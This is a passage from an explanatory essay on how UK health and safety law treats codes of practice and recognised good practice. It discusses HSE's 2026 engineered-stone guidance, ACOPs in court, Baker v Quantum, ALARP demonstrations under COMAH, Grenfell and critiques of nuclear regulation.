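
### Engineered stone in 2026

HSE itself wrote the guidance on engineered stone, a material made of crushed stone or minerals bound with resin and used in many kitchen worktops. It can contain up to 95 per cent crystalline silica, and cutting it releases a fine dust that can cause silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Silicosis usually takes decades to develop in people who work with natural stone, but recent cases suggest that engineered stone can cause it within months or years. In 2024, British doctors reported the country's first eight confirmed cases linked to the material. The median age was 34 and one of the workers had died, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Engineered Stone And The New Epidemic Of Lung Fibrosis* (2026), an article by a lawyer who represents silicosis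 sufferers.

The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 (COSHH) already required employers to prevent exposure to hazardous substances such as silica dust or, where that was not reasonably practicable, to control it adequately. HSE's *COSHH essentials for stone workers* also included a general sheet on cutting stone with hand-held tools, which called for respirators and ventilation. The British Occupational Hygiene Society's *Silica Dust Risks when working with Engineered Stone* (2025) dealt specifically with engineered stone. It warned that uncontrolled dry processing was a high risk and suggested either dust extraction on the tool or water suppression for small jobs during installation.

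HSE spent two years on research and discussions with the industry before it published its first sheet specifically for engineered stone, in May 2026. It reported that dry cutting typically exposes workers to five to ten times as much silica dust as wet cutting with equivalent tools. It also found that stone of the same quality was available with less silica. Many leading firms already used water suppression, which was good evidence that the method was feasible.

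HSE's *Cutting and polishing engineered stone using powered hand-held rotary tools* tells employers to work with stone containing the least crystalline silica, supply water at the tool and control the resulting mist, which contains silica. Workers should also wear powered respirators with an assigned protection factor of at least 20. The general sheet had accepted ventilation through doors and windows to clear the mist, but the new one calls for mechanical ventilation and a partly enclosed booth with its own extraction. A separate sheet covers automated cutting.

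The order of these measures largely follows HSE's conditions, with the less dangerous material first and the respirator as additional protection. A protection factor of 20 means the wearer should breathe in no more than a twentieth of the dust in the air. With the same respirator, a worker who cuts dry would still inhale five to ten times as much dust as one who cuts wet. Colleagues without respirators would have no protection from the extra dust.

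HSE was less consistent about the sheet's legal force. Its press release called dry cutting "unacceptable" and water suppression a "legal requirement", and some of the trade press reported a ban. But the sheet says that following it is not compulsory, and HSE's notes to the release explain that it is neither a new law nor a formal prohibition. A firm may still cut dry if it can demonstrate a control that works at least as well as water suppression. The notes are more accurate. The law requires adequate control, and HSE has now said that it does not expect dry cutting to achieve this.

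The instruction on silica content is also less clear than it could be, because HSE deliberately did not define "low" or "high". Mike Calcutt, a deputy director at HSE, told the kitchen trade magazine kbbreview in *Engineered stone ban avoided as silica crackdown begins* that firms should "go as far as they can when they can". HSE hopes that this will speed up a shift already under way in the market. But while an inspector can see whether there is water on the blade, they have no figure for judging the slab's silica content. The advice on water therefore meets HSE's own condition that good practice should be clearly specified much better than the advice on silica content does.

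Critics thought HSE should have gone further and removed the hazard. Australia banned engineered stone in 2024 after its regulators concluded that workplaces, particularly small ones, could not control the risk adequately in practice. Calcutt replied for HSE in kbbreview's *Will new guidelines solve the UK's silicosis crisis?* that its research confirmed that the controls can protect workers. Both conclusions could be true, because a control that works when people use it properly may still fail in a small workshop that competes on price. An older HSE study found that nearly half the exposure measurements at stonemasons exceeded the legal limit at the time, and that engineering controls were usually missing or of little use.

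HSE therefore backed the sheet with more than 1,000 inspections over 12 months. Calcutt said the aim was to visit everybody who uses engineered stone. AirQualityNews' *Four firms ordered to stop work in silicosis crackdown* reported that by June four firms had received prohibition notices ordering them to stop working with the material because their controls were inadequate.

Irwin Mitchell's *'Killer kitchen dust' crackdown* argues that the intention to enforce matters more than the wording, since the duties are old. This is probably true of the immediate effect on careless firms, but the wording gives inspectors something definite to enforce. Before May 2026 a fabricator could argue about what "adequate" control meant for this material, whereas now it has to show that its own method is as good as the one in the sheet.

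### Revising good practice and losing the status

An ACOP keeps its status until HSE revises it or withdraws approval. To revise one, HSE must again consult, obtain consent and give notice. To withdraw approval, it must consult the same bodies as it would for a new code, obtain the Secretary of State's consent and publish the date approval ends.

Other good practice can lose its status without any such formal step. HSE's design guide says that "relevant" good practice must be up to date, so an old trade guide can stop being a safe benchmark even if nobody has withdrawn it. Sometimes a replacement makes the change obvious, as when the 2009 fuel-storage guidance expressly superseded the task group's 2007 report.

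New knowledge often exposes a gap in an otherwise sound standard. Researchers who measured silica dust at two slate quarries found that some tasks around the main splitting work had no controls, and that HSE's guidance could be improved by covering those tasks. HSE published updated guidance sheets in October 2019. A review can also leave a standard unchanged. In May 2026, HSE kept the legal limit for asbestos at 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air because it found no clear evidence that a lower limit would reduce exposure or improve health (HSE, *May 2026 update and news*, 2026). That limit is law rather than good practice, but the same reasoning would apply to a code.

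Changes in technology and cost alter the sacrifice weighed against the risk. Once suppliers could offer low-silica stone of equal quality, fabricators gave up much less by switching, and HSE could reasonably expect more of them to switch.

A practice can also stop applying at one site while remaining good practice elsewhere. The trade body Oil & Gas UK describes an ageing offshore platform whose wells now produce more water and less gas, and whose operator has removed some of the equipment. The fire codes still call for water sprays around flammable material, but parts of the platform no longer contain enough of it to justify them, so the operator can remove the sprays there. Where the hazard remains, the operator cannot remove them merely because the platform is near the end of its life and repairs are expensive. Oil & Gas UK calls that argument "reverse ALARP" and rejects it.

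The engineered-stone sheet may prove temporary. In September 2026 a minister told MPs that HSE would use the results of its inspections and other work to assess whether further restrictions on the supply and use of the material were necessary, according to UK Parliament's *Silica* (2026). If the inspectors find that most workshops cannot control the dust even with the sheet to guide them, HSE will have to reconsider its judgement that these controls are enough.

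## What does following a code prove in court?

HSE can recognise a code and inspect firms against it, but it cannot rule that a firm has broken the law. In England and Wales, HSE and local authorities choose whom to prosecute, following HSE's Enforcement Policy Statement. At trial, the magistrates or jury decide whether the firm did what was reasonably practicable. HSE's *Proving the offence*, part of its legal guide for inspectors, treats this as a question of fact to be decided on the evidence. A code can be part of that evidence, but how much it proves depends on the type of code and whether the case is criminal or civil.

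### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must normally prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but under the general duties of the 1974 Act it has little to prove. It must show, for example, that the defendant was an employer and that the work put somebody at risk. Insurance Day's *Defence of reasonable practicability* reports a ruling that a risk of injury arising from a state of affairs at work is enough under sections 2 and 3, so the prosecution need not identify and prove specific breaches. But in *R v Chargot* (2008), Lord Hope held in the House of Lords that the Act covers material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against, not trivial or fanciful ones.

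Where the law requires something "so far as is practicable" or "so far as is reasonably practicable", section 40 requires the defendant to prove that it was not practicable, or not reasonably practicable, to do more than it did. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this is a full legal burden, and that it is justified and proportionate. The defendant therefore has to persuade the court, whereas someone who pleads self-defence only has to raise enough evidence for the court to consider the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it. The defendant only has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true, but loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

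### Breaking an Approved Code of Practice

Section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives ACOPs a special effect in criminal trials. Failing to observe an ACOP does not in itself make anyone liable to criminal or civil proceedings. But if the prosecution proves that the defendant failed to observe a provision relevant to something it has to prove, the court must treat that matter as proved unless the defendant satisfies the court that it complied with the law in some other way.

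Suppose an Approved Code of Practice calls for weekly checks on a machine guard and a firm checks monthly. If the prosecution proves that the firm missed the weekly checks, the firm must show that it kept the guard effective by other means, perhaps with a sensor that stops the machine whenever the guard slips. The prosecution does not also have to prove that monthly checks were inadequate.

Section 40 already makes the defendant prove what was reasonably practicable, so section 17 probably helps the prosecution most on matters it would otherwise have to prove, such as whether a machine was unsafe. The prosecution also does not have to prove that a notice approving a code is genuine, because the court presumes it is unless somebody proves otherwise.

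Section 17 deals with what happens when a firm departs from an ACOP, but it does not make following one a defence. HSE says that following an ACOP is enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers, but section 17 contains no such rule. A court would still need a strong reason to convict a firm that had done exactly what the code advised.

### Guidance and standards as evidence

HSE's ordinary guidance, British Standards and trade guides have no special effect under section 17. Ignoring one does not in itself prove any part of the case against a firm, and a firm that followed one must still persuade the court that it could not reasonably have done more.

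HSE and industry guidance can still be powerful evidence. HSE advises its prosecutors not to rely on section 40 alone but to show, as part of their own case, what the defendant could reasonably have done (known as advance rebuttal). The prosecutor might call an expert, or use the guidance to show that the danger was foreseeable and that other firms routinely controlled it. The prosecution may lose the chance to bring this evidence once it has closed its case. When sentencing, the court may also consider how far the defendant fell short of the appropriate standard.

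### When a whole industry does too little

Most of the case law on how much weight common practice carries comes from civil claims, in which injured workers sue for compensation. The leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd* (2011). Both sides accepted the test for negligence that Mr Justice Swanwick set out in *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968).

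Swanwick asked what a reasonable and prudent employer would do. The employer may follow a recognised and general practice that others have followed for a substantial period without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be "clearly bad". Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date. An employer who knows more than average about the risk may have to take greater than average precautions.

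Noise had been deafening shipyard workers for generations, but their employers had treated it as an inescapable part of the job and done almost nothing about it. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), Mr Justice Mustill had to decide when this inaction became negligence. He rejected any date around the Second World War and thought even 1951, when a new earplug reached the British market with little notice, was too early to expect action. He thought 1973 was much too late and settled on 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published the booklet *Noise and the Worker*. After that, he held, employers had no excuse for ignorance, and reasonably effective ear muffs were available.

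Employers who had offered their workers nothing were therefore liable from 1963, even though their competitors had done the same. Mustill thought that an industry's practice influences the legal standard but does not decide it. He added that a court should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow".

### The 90-decibel code

In *Baker v Quantum*, employers relied on an official code in their defence. Seven workers from the knitting industry of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire brought test cases against four companies. Only one worker, Mrs Baker, proved that noise at work had damaged her hearing. She started at a factory in Sutton in Ashfield in 1971, aged 15, and worked for 18 years in noise that averaged about 85 or 86 decibels over an eight-hour day. The trial judge valued her slight hearing loss, and the noise's slight contribution to her tinnitus, at £5,000.

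The Department of Employment had published a code of practice on noise in 1972. A subcommittee of a body representing employers and workers had prepared it, using new research on how noise damages hearing. The code set a limit of 90 decibels for eight hours of steady noise. Above that level, employers had to reduce the noise or provide ear protectors. Every 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, so a worker at the limit was exposed to about two and a half times as much as Mrs Baker was at 86 decibels. The code predated the 1974 Act and was not an ACOP.

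The code also warned that people vary greatly in how easily noise harms them and that the limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk. It described 90 decibels as a maximum acceptable level, not a desirable one. In 1976, British Standard BS 5330 gave employers a way to estimate how many workers would lose some hearing at lower levels, but referred them to the 1972 code for the acceptable limit.

In practice, everyone worked to 90 decibels. Consulting engineers gave that figure to their clients, and HSE's inspectors concentrated on the many workplaces that exceeded it. In 1975 a factory inspector measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly, one of the four companies, and recommended no action. The trial judge, Judge Inglis, concluded that an average employer could reasonably rely on the code until the late 1980s. By then a European directive had set new duties starting at 85 decibels, and the Health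 and Safety Commission had consulted on how to bring them into British law. He allowed employers about two more years to put protection in place, until 1 January 1990, when the new regulations came into force.

None of the employers had asked which of their workers were at risk, or how great the risk was. Judge Inglis held that, because of the official limit, this failure was not a breach of duty. In *Edwards*, by contrast, the Coal Board lost. Its officials had never considered whether to support the road where the miner died, and the Board had no code that settled the question.

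The Supreme Court restored Judge Inglis's decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, thought the statistics offered no better dividing line than the code. According to the tables in BS 5330, 40 years of exposure raised the proportion of 60-year-olds with a given degree of hearing loss by about 6 percentage points at 86 decibels, 5 at 85 and 4 at 84. If any measurable risk required action, employers would have had to act at 80 decibels, which nobody in authority had asked of them in the 1970s.

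Mrs Baker also relied on section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had held that what counts as safe does not change with time, so a workplace where 85 decibels deafened a worker was unsafe, whatever level of risk officials accepted. It had made her employer liable from January 1978 and awarded her two-thirds of the £5,000. The majority in the Supreme Court held that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, and that the worker must first prove that the workplace was unsafe by those standards. The code therefore helped the employers before they had to prove anything about reasonable practicability. Robert O'Leary, one of Mrs Baker's barristers, wrote in Solicitors Journal that the ruling overturned a long-standing Court of Appeal authority and was "unsatisfactory in some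 crucial areas".

### Firms that knew more

Judge Inglis held two of the companies to an earlier date. Meridian belonged to the large textile group Courtaulds, which had a medical officer and set up a noise committee. In 1983 its legal department and medical officer strongly recommended ear protectors for everyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. Courtaulds had also opposed a European proposal for an 85-decibel limit because of the cost, not because it thought such noise harmless. At Pretty Polly, an internal memorandum of December 1982 tabulated the risks at 85 decibels and stated that zero risk would require a limit of 80.

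The judge found that both companies understood the danger by the beginning of 1983 and allowed them two years to act, so they could be liable from the beginning of 1985. The Court of Appeal allowed only six to nine months. It also moved Quantum, the company responsible for Mrs Baker's claim, into the better-informed group because one of its managers had known about the European proposal. The Supreme Court reversed both changes.

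| Employer | Trial judge | Court of Appeal | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy Warwick | January 1990 | January 1988 | January 1990 |
| Quantum | January 1990 | Late 1983 | January 1990 |
| Meridian and Pretty Polly | January 1985 | Late 1983 | January 1985 |

*Dates from which each employer could be liable in negligence for noise between 85 and 90 decibels*

Lord Mance saw no good reason to treat Courtaulds and Pretty Polly as better informed than the other companies. He argued that they had discovered nothing new, because the facts about noise had been public since the 1970s, and had only formed a different opinion about what to do. Judge Inglis had admitted that it was "not attractive" for a company with a safety department to be worse off than one that remained ignorant. Lord Mance went further and said that the two companies were being blamed for acting on their own initiative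 but not doing enough.

Lord Dyson disagreed. He thought the companies were liable because an employer's duty is to its own workers, and they had realised that the code's limit was no longer acceptable for theirs. Lord Mance would have moved Courtaulds' date to the end of 1988, a year before the average employer's, because Courtaulds had already surveyed its factories and needed less time to act. He did not win a majority, so January 1985 stood for both companies.

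Lord Dyson's argument is stronger as far as the workers are concerned, since an employer that expects noise to damage people's hearing has little excuse for leaving them unprotected. But as Lord Mance pointed out, a company that investigates a hazard and writes down its conclusions creates evidence against itself.

### The dissent

Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke would have held the employers liable from the late 1970s. Lord Kerr argued mainly that the employers could not rely on the code's limit and ignore its warning. Nobody had told them that noise below 90 decibels was safe. They had learned in 1972 that some workers would still be at risk, and from 1976 they could estimate how many. The minister who introduced the code had called it a "blueprint for action", and Lord Kerr was certain that it did not justify inaction.

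Lord Kerr was especially critical of an engineer who had advised companies throughout the period. The engineer accepted that he had advised them on how to comply with the legislation and the code, not on how to avoid foreseeable harm. Lord Kerr thought employers should have asked about avoiding harm. He also relied on an unchallenged finding that the cost or difficulty of offering ear protectors at noise levels below 90 decibels would never have been a valid reason for not doing so.

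That finding is the strongest part of the dissent. If the employers had applied the *Edwards* test in 1977 and weighed cheap ear protectors against permanent hearing loss, they would probably have had to offer the protectors. The majority answered that a reasonable employer did not have to repeat the weighing when an expert committee had done it and the authorities still supported the result. Lord Saville, the third judge in the majority, thought the opposing view depended largely on hindsight.

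### An "unjustified gloss"

The case is also well known for Lord Mance's remark about the ALARP test in paragraph 84 of the judgment. The Court of Appeal had suggested that an employer may refuse a precaution only if there is "at least a substantial disproportion" between the cost and the risk. Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, which requires the employer simply to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. If he was right, the test does not require "gross" disproportion either.

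He had some support from an older House of Lords case, *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), which also concerned a miner killed by a rock fall that nobody could have detected in advance. The mine owner won. Lord Reid held that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. He considered how rare the danger was and how much trouble and expense would be involved, but also that the precaution would have given incomplete protection and a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could be the only measure.

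However, paragraph 84 does not bind later courts. The employers had already won on the meaning of "safe", and Lord Mance said that the Court of Appeal's approach to reasonable practicability did not strictly arise. Lord Dyson expressly adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark itself, and he accepted *Edwards* as the classic explanation of the test. Lord Saville agreed with both of them in a short paragraph that did not mention the point. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) overstates the remark's authority by attributing it to "the Court". Nail's law firm had lobbied for the change in the law that the government now plans to make. HSE still gave gross disproportion as the test when it updated its guide for inspectors in 2021.

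### How long a code protects

Lord Dyson said that no rule of law makes a code the standard of care. Following one will often defeat a negligence claim, but he gave three examples of codes that might not protect an employer: a code that interested parties had lobbied to weaken, a code for a field where employers, unions and legislators had all become resigned to the harm, as in *Thompson*, and a code that had fallen behind the technology and the science. He thought the 1972 code had none of these faults because an expert committee had prepared it carefully.

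A published code protects an employer who reasonably relies on it, until the employer has good reason to know better. "Relies" is slightly misleading, because the judge held that Guy Warwick, the smallest of the four companies, had not been negligent even though nobody there seems to have heard of the 1972 code. He used the code as evidence of what a reasonable employer would have done, and judged the company by whether its conduct met that standard.

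*Baker v Quantum* also gives some idea of when an employer should know better than to rely on a code. Neither the publication of BS 5330 nor the European Commission's first proposal for an 85-decibel limit was enough for an average employer. No one in industry was using the BS 5330 tables to assess risk, and the proposal was controversial and was withdrawn in 1984. Employers lost the code's protection when an agreed directive and an official consultation showed that the authorities no longer accepted the risk and that employers would have to do more, even though the science had hardly changed since the early 1970s.

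Courtaulds and Pretty Polly lost the protection earlier because of what their own staff had concluded. This limits the freedom HSE gives firms to relax from best practice to the accepted standard. A firm that chose best practice because it had found that the accepted standard leaves people in danger may be negligent if it goes back.

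## When is following good practice not enough?

Following a sound code is not always enough at a particular site. HSE usually accepts good practice alone for everyday hazards, but it may ask for more when one accident could harm many people, when the practice only partly covers the circumstances, when a firm combines systems that are acceptable separately, or when a technology is too new to have settled practice.

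### Where coverage runs out

In its guide for inspectors, HSE gives the example of a site where a single event could harm large numbers of people and the circumstances are "not fully within the scope of the good practice". Both conditions matter, because the safety consultants Rushton and Finch (2018), in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, suggest that even at major-hazard sites, searching for further measures may be disproportionate if recognised practice covers an activity completely.

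Good practice rarely covers such sites completely, though. The overfill benchmark that followed Buncefield applies in full only to petrol tanks with walls more than 5 metres high. The operator of a 4-metre tank can use it as a good starting point but must still work out how much of it to adopt.

Meeting the standard for each part of a facility may also not be enough. HSE supports codes for components and subsystems that many firms use repeatedly, but says that the designer of a complex or high-hazard facility must also consider the risks of the whole, because combining the parts may increase them. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump and its high-temperature alarm each meet the relevant standard but share a power supply. A single power cut would stop the pump and silence the alarm, letting the reactor overheat without warning. Looking at the whole plant can also reveal a cheap improvement, in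 this case a separate supply for the alarm.

### The five steps

For high-hazard or complex cases like these, HSE expects the duty-holder to:

1. review how accidents could happen and the arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating them;
2. identify the relevant good practice;
3. comply with it as far as it applies;
4. ask whether any other measures would reduce the risk further;
5. decide which of those measures are reasonably practicable, and carry them out.

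In an ordinary workplace, a firm can usually stop once it has complied with the standards. The company that runs the chemical plant also has to look for measures the standards leave out, such as the £20,000 sensor, which cost well under its ceiling of about £46,000.

A company that did not want the sensor might commission a study that put the chance of an explosion at 1 in a million a year instead of 1 in 100,000. The ceiling would fall to about £4,600, and the sensor would no longer look reasonably practicable. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn instruction to inspectors of hazardous installations, accepted that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to change the decision on the sensor.

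The plant's history would not settle the argument either. If the true chance of an explosion were 1 in 10,000 a year, the plant would have a 99.75 per cent chance of running for 25 years without one. At 1 in 100,000 a year, that chance would be 99.98 per cent. A clean record is almost equally likely in both cases, so it gives very little evidence about which rate is correct.

Where the potential consequences are high, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. An inspector might ask how an explosion could start, whether a sensor would detect the problem in time, and whether similar plants have one. If the answers support installing the sensor, the company needs more than a low estimated probability of failure to justify refusing.

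This preference could be abused to demand any device an engineer can imagine. The withdrawn instruction set a reasonable limit by telling inspectors to invoke the precautionary principle only if evidence or a plausible account of cause and effect gave them good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, and if the science was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule the measure out with confidence. Cost still counts, but a doubtful estimate of probability is no longer enough by itself to reject a measure.

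### What a safety report must show

The COMAH regulations, which govern fuel depots such as Buncefield, make this extra scrutiny routine. Regulation 5 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* keeps the duty to take "all measures necessary", which HSE equates with ALARP, and requires every operator to demonstrate to the authorities that it has taken these measures.

Rushton and Finch argue that the duty to demonstrate adds less than it seems to. Firms have had to control their risks since 1974, and all but the smallest have had to write down their assessments since 1999. Under COMAH, they must also show their reasoning to the regulator. That is still a considerable change, because a firm must defend its judgement before an accident, not only in court afterwards.

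Operators of upper-tier sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances, do this in a safety report. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids tells assessors to check that the operator has identified every major accident hazard and put in place the measures needed to control it. The report must estimate the extent and severity of the harm, including the deaths and serious injuries expected in the worst case. The guide gives the example of a report that fails because it leaves out the sudden failure of a vessel and the loss of its entire contents. Showing that the vessel met its design code would not make up for the omission.

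HSE wrote the guide for the 1999 version of the regulations but still lists it for assessors. HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* says that the content assessors look for has not changed.

An ALARP demonstration starts with good practice. At a low-hazard site, the measures in codes and standards will usually be enough. As the hazard grows, the operator must also say what further measures are possible and which are reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has also withdrawn, put these questions more bluntly: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE expected only a minority of operators to have nothing left to suggest short of closing the plant.

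Under the same guidance, how detailed an operator's answer had to be depended on which of the three bands its risks fell into. An operator whose risks were broadly acceptable could rely on established practice if it was relevant and up to date. In the middle band, where the chemical plant falls, the operator had to make a case specific to the site. Above that, the operator had to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

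A risk can be small for each person but serious for a town. If an accident had a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing 500 people, the risk to each of them would be in the lowest band, "broadly acceptable", but the accident would be a catastrophe. HSE therefore accepted good practice alone only if the risk of many deaths at once was also broadly acceptable, and no individual or group faced relatively high risks that were not ALARP.

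HSE was less clear about what inspectors should do if the risk of many deaths was the only justification for a measure. HSE told them in one instruction that the operator must implement it, but said in the other that its policy was not to enforce risk reductions on that ground alone. An operator who read both could reasonably have wondered whether the measure was compulsory.

### Workers, neighbours and neighbouring plants

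A standard that protects workers may do little to protect the public. The assessment guide warns that some standards address only risks to workers, so the operator may have to justify using them for the public. In its withdrawn instruction, HSE said that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public.

Workers and the public need different protection. A worker can have a respirator and practise an evacuation, but a patient in a nearby hospital may be unable to leave. A precaution can also move the danger from one group to the other. HSE gives the example of an extraction system that takes fumes away from employees and pumps them outside, where the public may breathe them. The operator has to subtract that added harm from the benefit to its workers. Conversely, replacing a bulk tank with drums reduces the danger to neighbours but exposes the workers who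 change the drums. Inspectors were told to consider the risks to workers and to the public separately, since a measure that is enough for one group may not be enough for the other.

Several sites can also endanger the same household. HSE studied this at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where different companies ran major-hazard sites and a new refinery had been proposed. The first study, published in 1978, found the combined risks unacceptable, and industry agreed to reduce them. A second study in 1981, which took account of the proposed measures and used better assessment methods, put the risks about 20 times lower. The person most at risk still had a roughly 1 in 29,000 chance of being killed each year, about a third of today's limit for the public.

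HSE decided that nobody needed to do more, and critics accused it of tolerating too much risk. It replied that it had to judge each case on its own risks, consequences and costs. HSE later concluded from this that where several sites put the same person at risk, the combined risk must be ALARP and below 1 in 10,000 a year. An operator cannot show this just by complying with a standard, because the standard does not account for the risks from neighbouring sites.

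### When the technology is new

A firm whose technology has no settled practice must assess the risk from first principles, but it can usually draw on some existing guidance. HSE tells inspectors to judge the design by general principles, such as removing a hazard before trying to control it, and by any good practice that partly applies. For example, a firm with a new way of storing fuel can still follow existing standards for its pipes and electrical equipment.

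HSE also expects a new facility to carry no more risk than the best existing practice for comparable functions. This gives the firm a benchmark even where no standard exists. It works less well for an activity with no real counterpart, and the firm has an interest in choosing a comparison that is easy to meet.

HSE recommends that a firm choosing between designs start with the safest practicable one. The firm should adopt that design unless it can show that doing so is not reasonably practicable, and then consider the next safest. A firm that starts with the cheapest design may never seriously consider the safest. HSE finds it hard to see how anyone could demonstrate ALARP without mentioning the options they discarded.

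The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose, using invented figures, a firm starts from a basic design it knows to be reasonably practicable. An enclosed design would cost £200,000 more than the basic one and prevent £70,000 of expected harm. A fully automated design would cost £500,000 more than the basic one and prevent £90,000.

| Comparison | Extra cost | Extra benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
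|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed with basic | £200,000 | £70,000 | 2.9 |
| Automated with basic | £500,000 | £90,000 | 5.6 |
| Automated with enclosed | £300,000 | £20,000 | 15 |

At a factor of 10, both improvements pass when the firm compares them with the basic design, so it should choose automation, which leaves less risk. But automation fails by a wide margin when the firm compares it with enclosure. HSE says that firms should compare every option with the same starting point, which favours automation. The firm could answer that HSE's own design guide recommends looking for sharp changes in cost or risk between one option and the next. Firms can avoid this sort of argument by following good practice, but without it they need to choose their comparison carefully.

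The numbers will usually be rough as well. HSE advises firms with complex facilities to consider several assessment techniques and to test how far the result depends on uncertain assumptions. If a business cannot achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE cannot reject that design to stop the business. It can only ask how to make the design as safe as reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare.

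### Practice that everyone follows

A settled practice, even a universal one, can also fall short of the law, as HSE warns duty-holders. Competitors copy one another, and when disasters happen only once in a generation, they have little reason to doubt what everyone else does. The June 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, shows that official guidance can make the problem worse.

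Building work comes under a different legal regime. The Building Regulations 2010 require external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", without limiting this duty to what is reasonably practicable. The government's Approved Document B explains how to meet the fire safety requirements, but it is not an ACOP. Under the Building Act 1984, departing from it tends to establish liability and following it tends to disprove liability, but neither is conclusive. The local authority's building control department, not HSE, was responsible for checking the tower's refurbishment.

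That refurbishment covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Approved Document B accepted external surfaces rated Class 0 in small-scale tests of how a surface behaves in a fire. A panel could earn this rating because its metal skin shielded the plastic during the test, but the plastic could still feed a fire on a real wall.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024), in its *Phase 2 Report*, criticised both the government and the industry. In 2001, a panel with this type of core burned violently in large-scale tests for the government. The department responsible kept the results confidential and did not tighten its guidance on Class 0. In 2013 a coroner called for a review of Approved Document B after a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, had killed six people, but officials did not treat the matter as urgent. The Inquiry concluded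 that by 2016 the department was well aware of the risks and had failed to act on them.

The document stated that it was guidance for common building situations, and it warned that combustible cladding could be a danger on tall buildings. Many people in the construction industry mistakenly treated it as a definitive statement of the law. The Inquiry recommended that each section carry a clear warning that the legal requirements are in the regulations and that following the guidance will not necessarily satisfy them.

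Because the regimes differ, Grenfell does not prove that the practices HSE recognises are unreliable. But both regimes combine a broad legal duty with more detailed guidance, and people under pressure to finish a job will be tempted to read only the guidance. HSE counts a practice as good only when it is applied to a relevant case in an appropriate manner, so reading the guidance alone is not enough. This condition protects people only if someone checks that the practice fits the case and the regulator revises the practice when the evidence turns against it. In *Baker v Quantum*, employers could at least point to an official limit that the authorities still publicly supported. At Grenfell, officials had evidence against their own guidance, and most people using the guidance had never seen that evidence.

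### Is the benchmark useless where it matters most?

One objection is that good practice seems to be of little use as a benchmark if it isn't enough when the stakes are highest. It is a dependable guide for ladders and saws, where a mistake might injure one person, but the operator of a chemical plant that could kill hundreds still has to argue from first principles that the plant is safe enough.

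A minimum standard is more useful than the objection implies, because it applies whatever the risk estimate. A company cannot use an optimistic probability to avoid the standard's precautions. This is most valuable for rare disasters, where probabilities are least reliable and an optimistic one is hardest to disprove.

Good practice also leaves much less to argue about. Rushton and Finch say that the shortest ALARP demonstration needs only two claims, that recognised practice covers the whole activity and that the firm is following it. In the longest, the firm reviews the coverage, closes the gaps as far as reasonably practicable, and justifies rejecting each further measure. Even then, the firm does not have to work out from scratch why the plant needs its ordinary valves and alarms, so the firm and the regulator can spend their time on the unusual parts of the site.

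The objection is partly right, because the questions that standards leave open are often the hardest. Standards for rare disasters such as explosions also get less correction from experience than standards for everyday accidents such as falls from ladders, so a bad rule may look sound for decades. To find such a fault before it causes an accident, a firm has to study how its own plant could fail, so it makes sense that HSE's steps begin with accident scenarios and only then turn to the standards.

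## Does the benchmark ask for too much?

Good practice can also cost more than it is worth. Critics say that advice written for inspectors comes to be treated as a set of rules, and that firms then go beyond the rules to avoid an argument with the regulator. The fullest version of this criticism is in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a taskforce's report to the Prime Minister on civil and defence nuclear regulation. The review calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It puts much of the blame on over-cautious regulation, but also blames government indecision and an industry with little reason to cut its costs.

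### How guidance turns into a rule

ONR, the nuclear regulator, publishes Safety Assessment Principles and more detailed technical guides. Inspectors use them to judge whether an operator has reduced risks to ALARP. The documents include advice on "relevant good practice", ONR's name for recognised good practice. Fingleton found that operators and designers commonly treat these documents as a list of requirements. Some people in the industry mistakenly call relevant good practice "regulatory good practice". Companies short of experienced staff rely on the guides most, because following them takes less expertise than defending an alternative.

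His main example is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for generic design assessment, the process in which UK regulators examine a reactor design before anyone builds it at a particular site. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, high in the reactor building, as is standard for boiling water reactors. Hitachi-GE argued from international experience that this was ALARP. Some ONR inspectors disagreed and cited as good practice a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. They raised alternatives including dual lifting systems, major changes to the building and a ramp that would have needed a 230-metre structure. According to Fingleton, these were grossly disproportionate and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after a challenge that took a good deal of time and money.

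On this account, the inspectors misjudged whether the 30 cm limit was relevant. Nobody disputed that it was good practice at Sizewell B, but HSE's definition requires a standard to fit the case. Still, an inspector has to compare a new design with something, and Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since Sizewell B in 1995. New designs have few codes of their own and little operating history, so a benchmark based on established practice tends to favour the design the industry built most recently.

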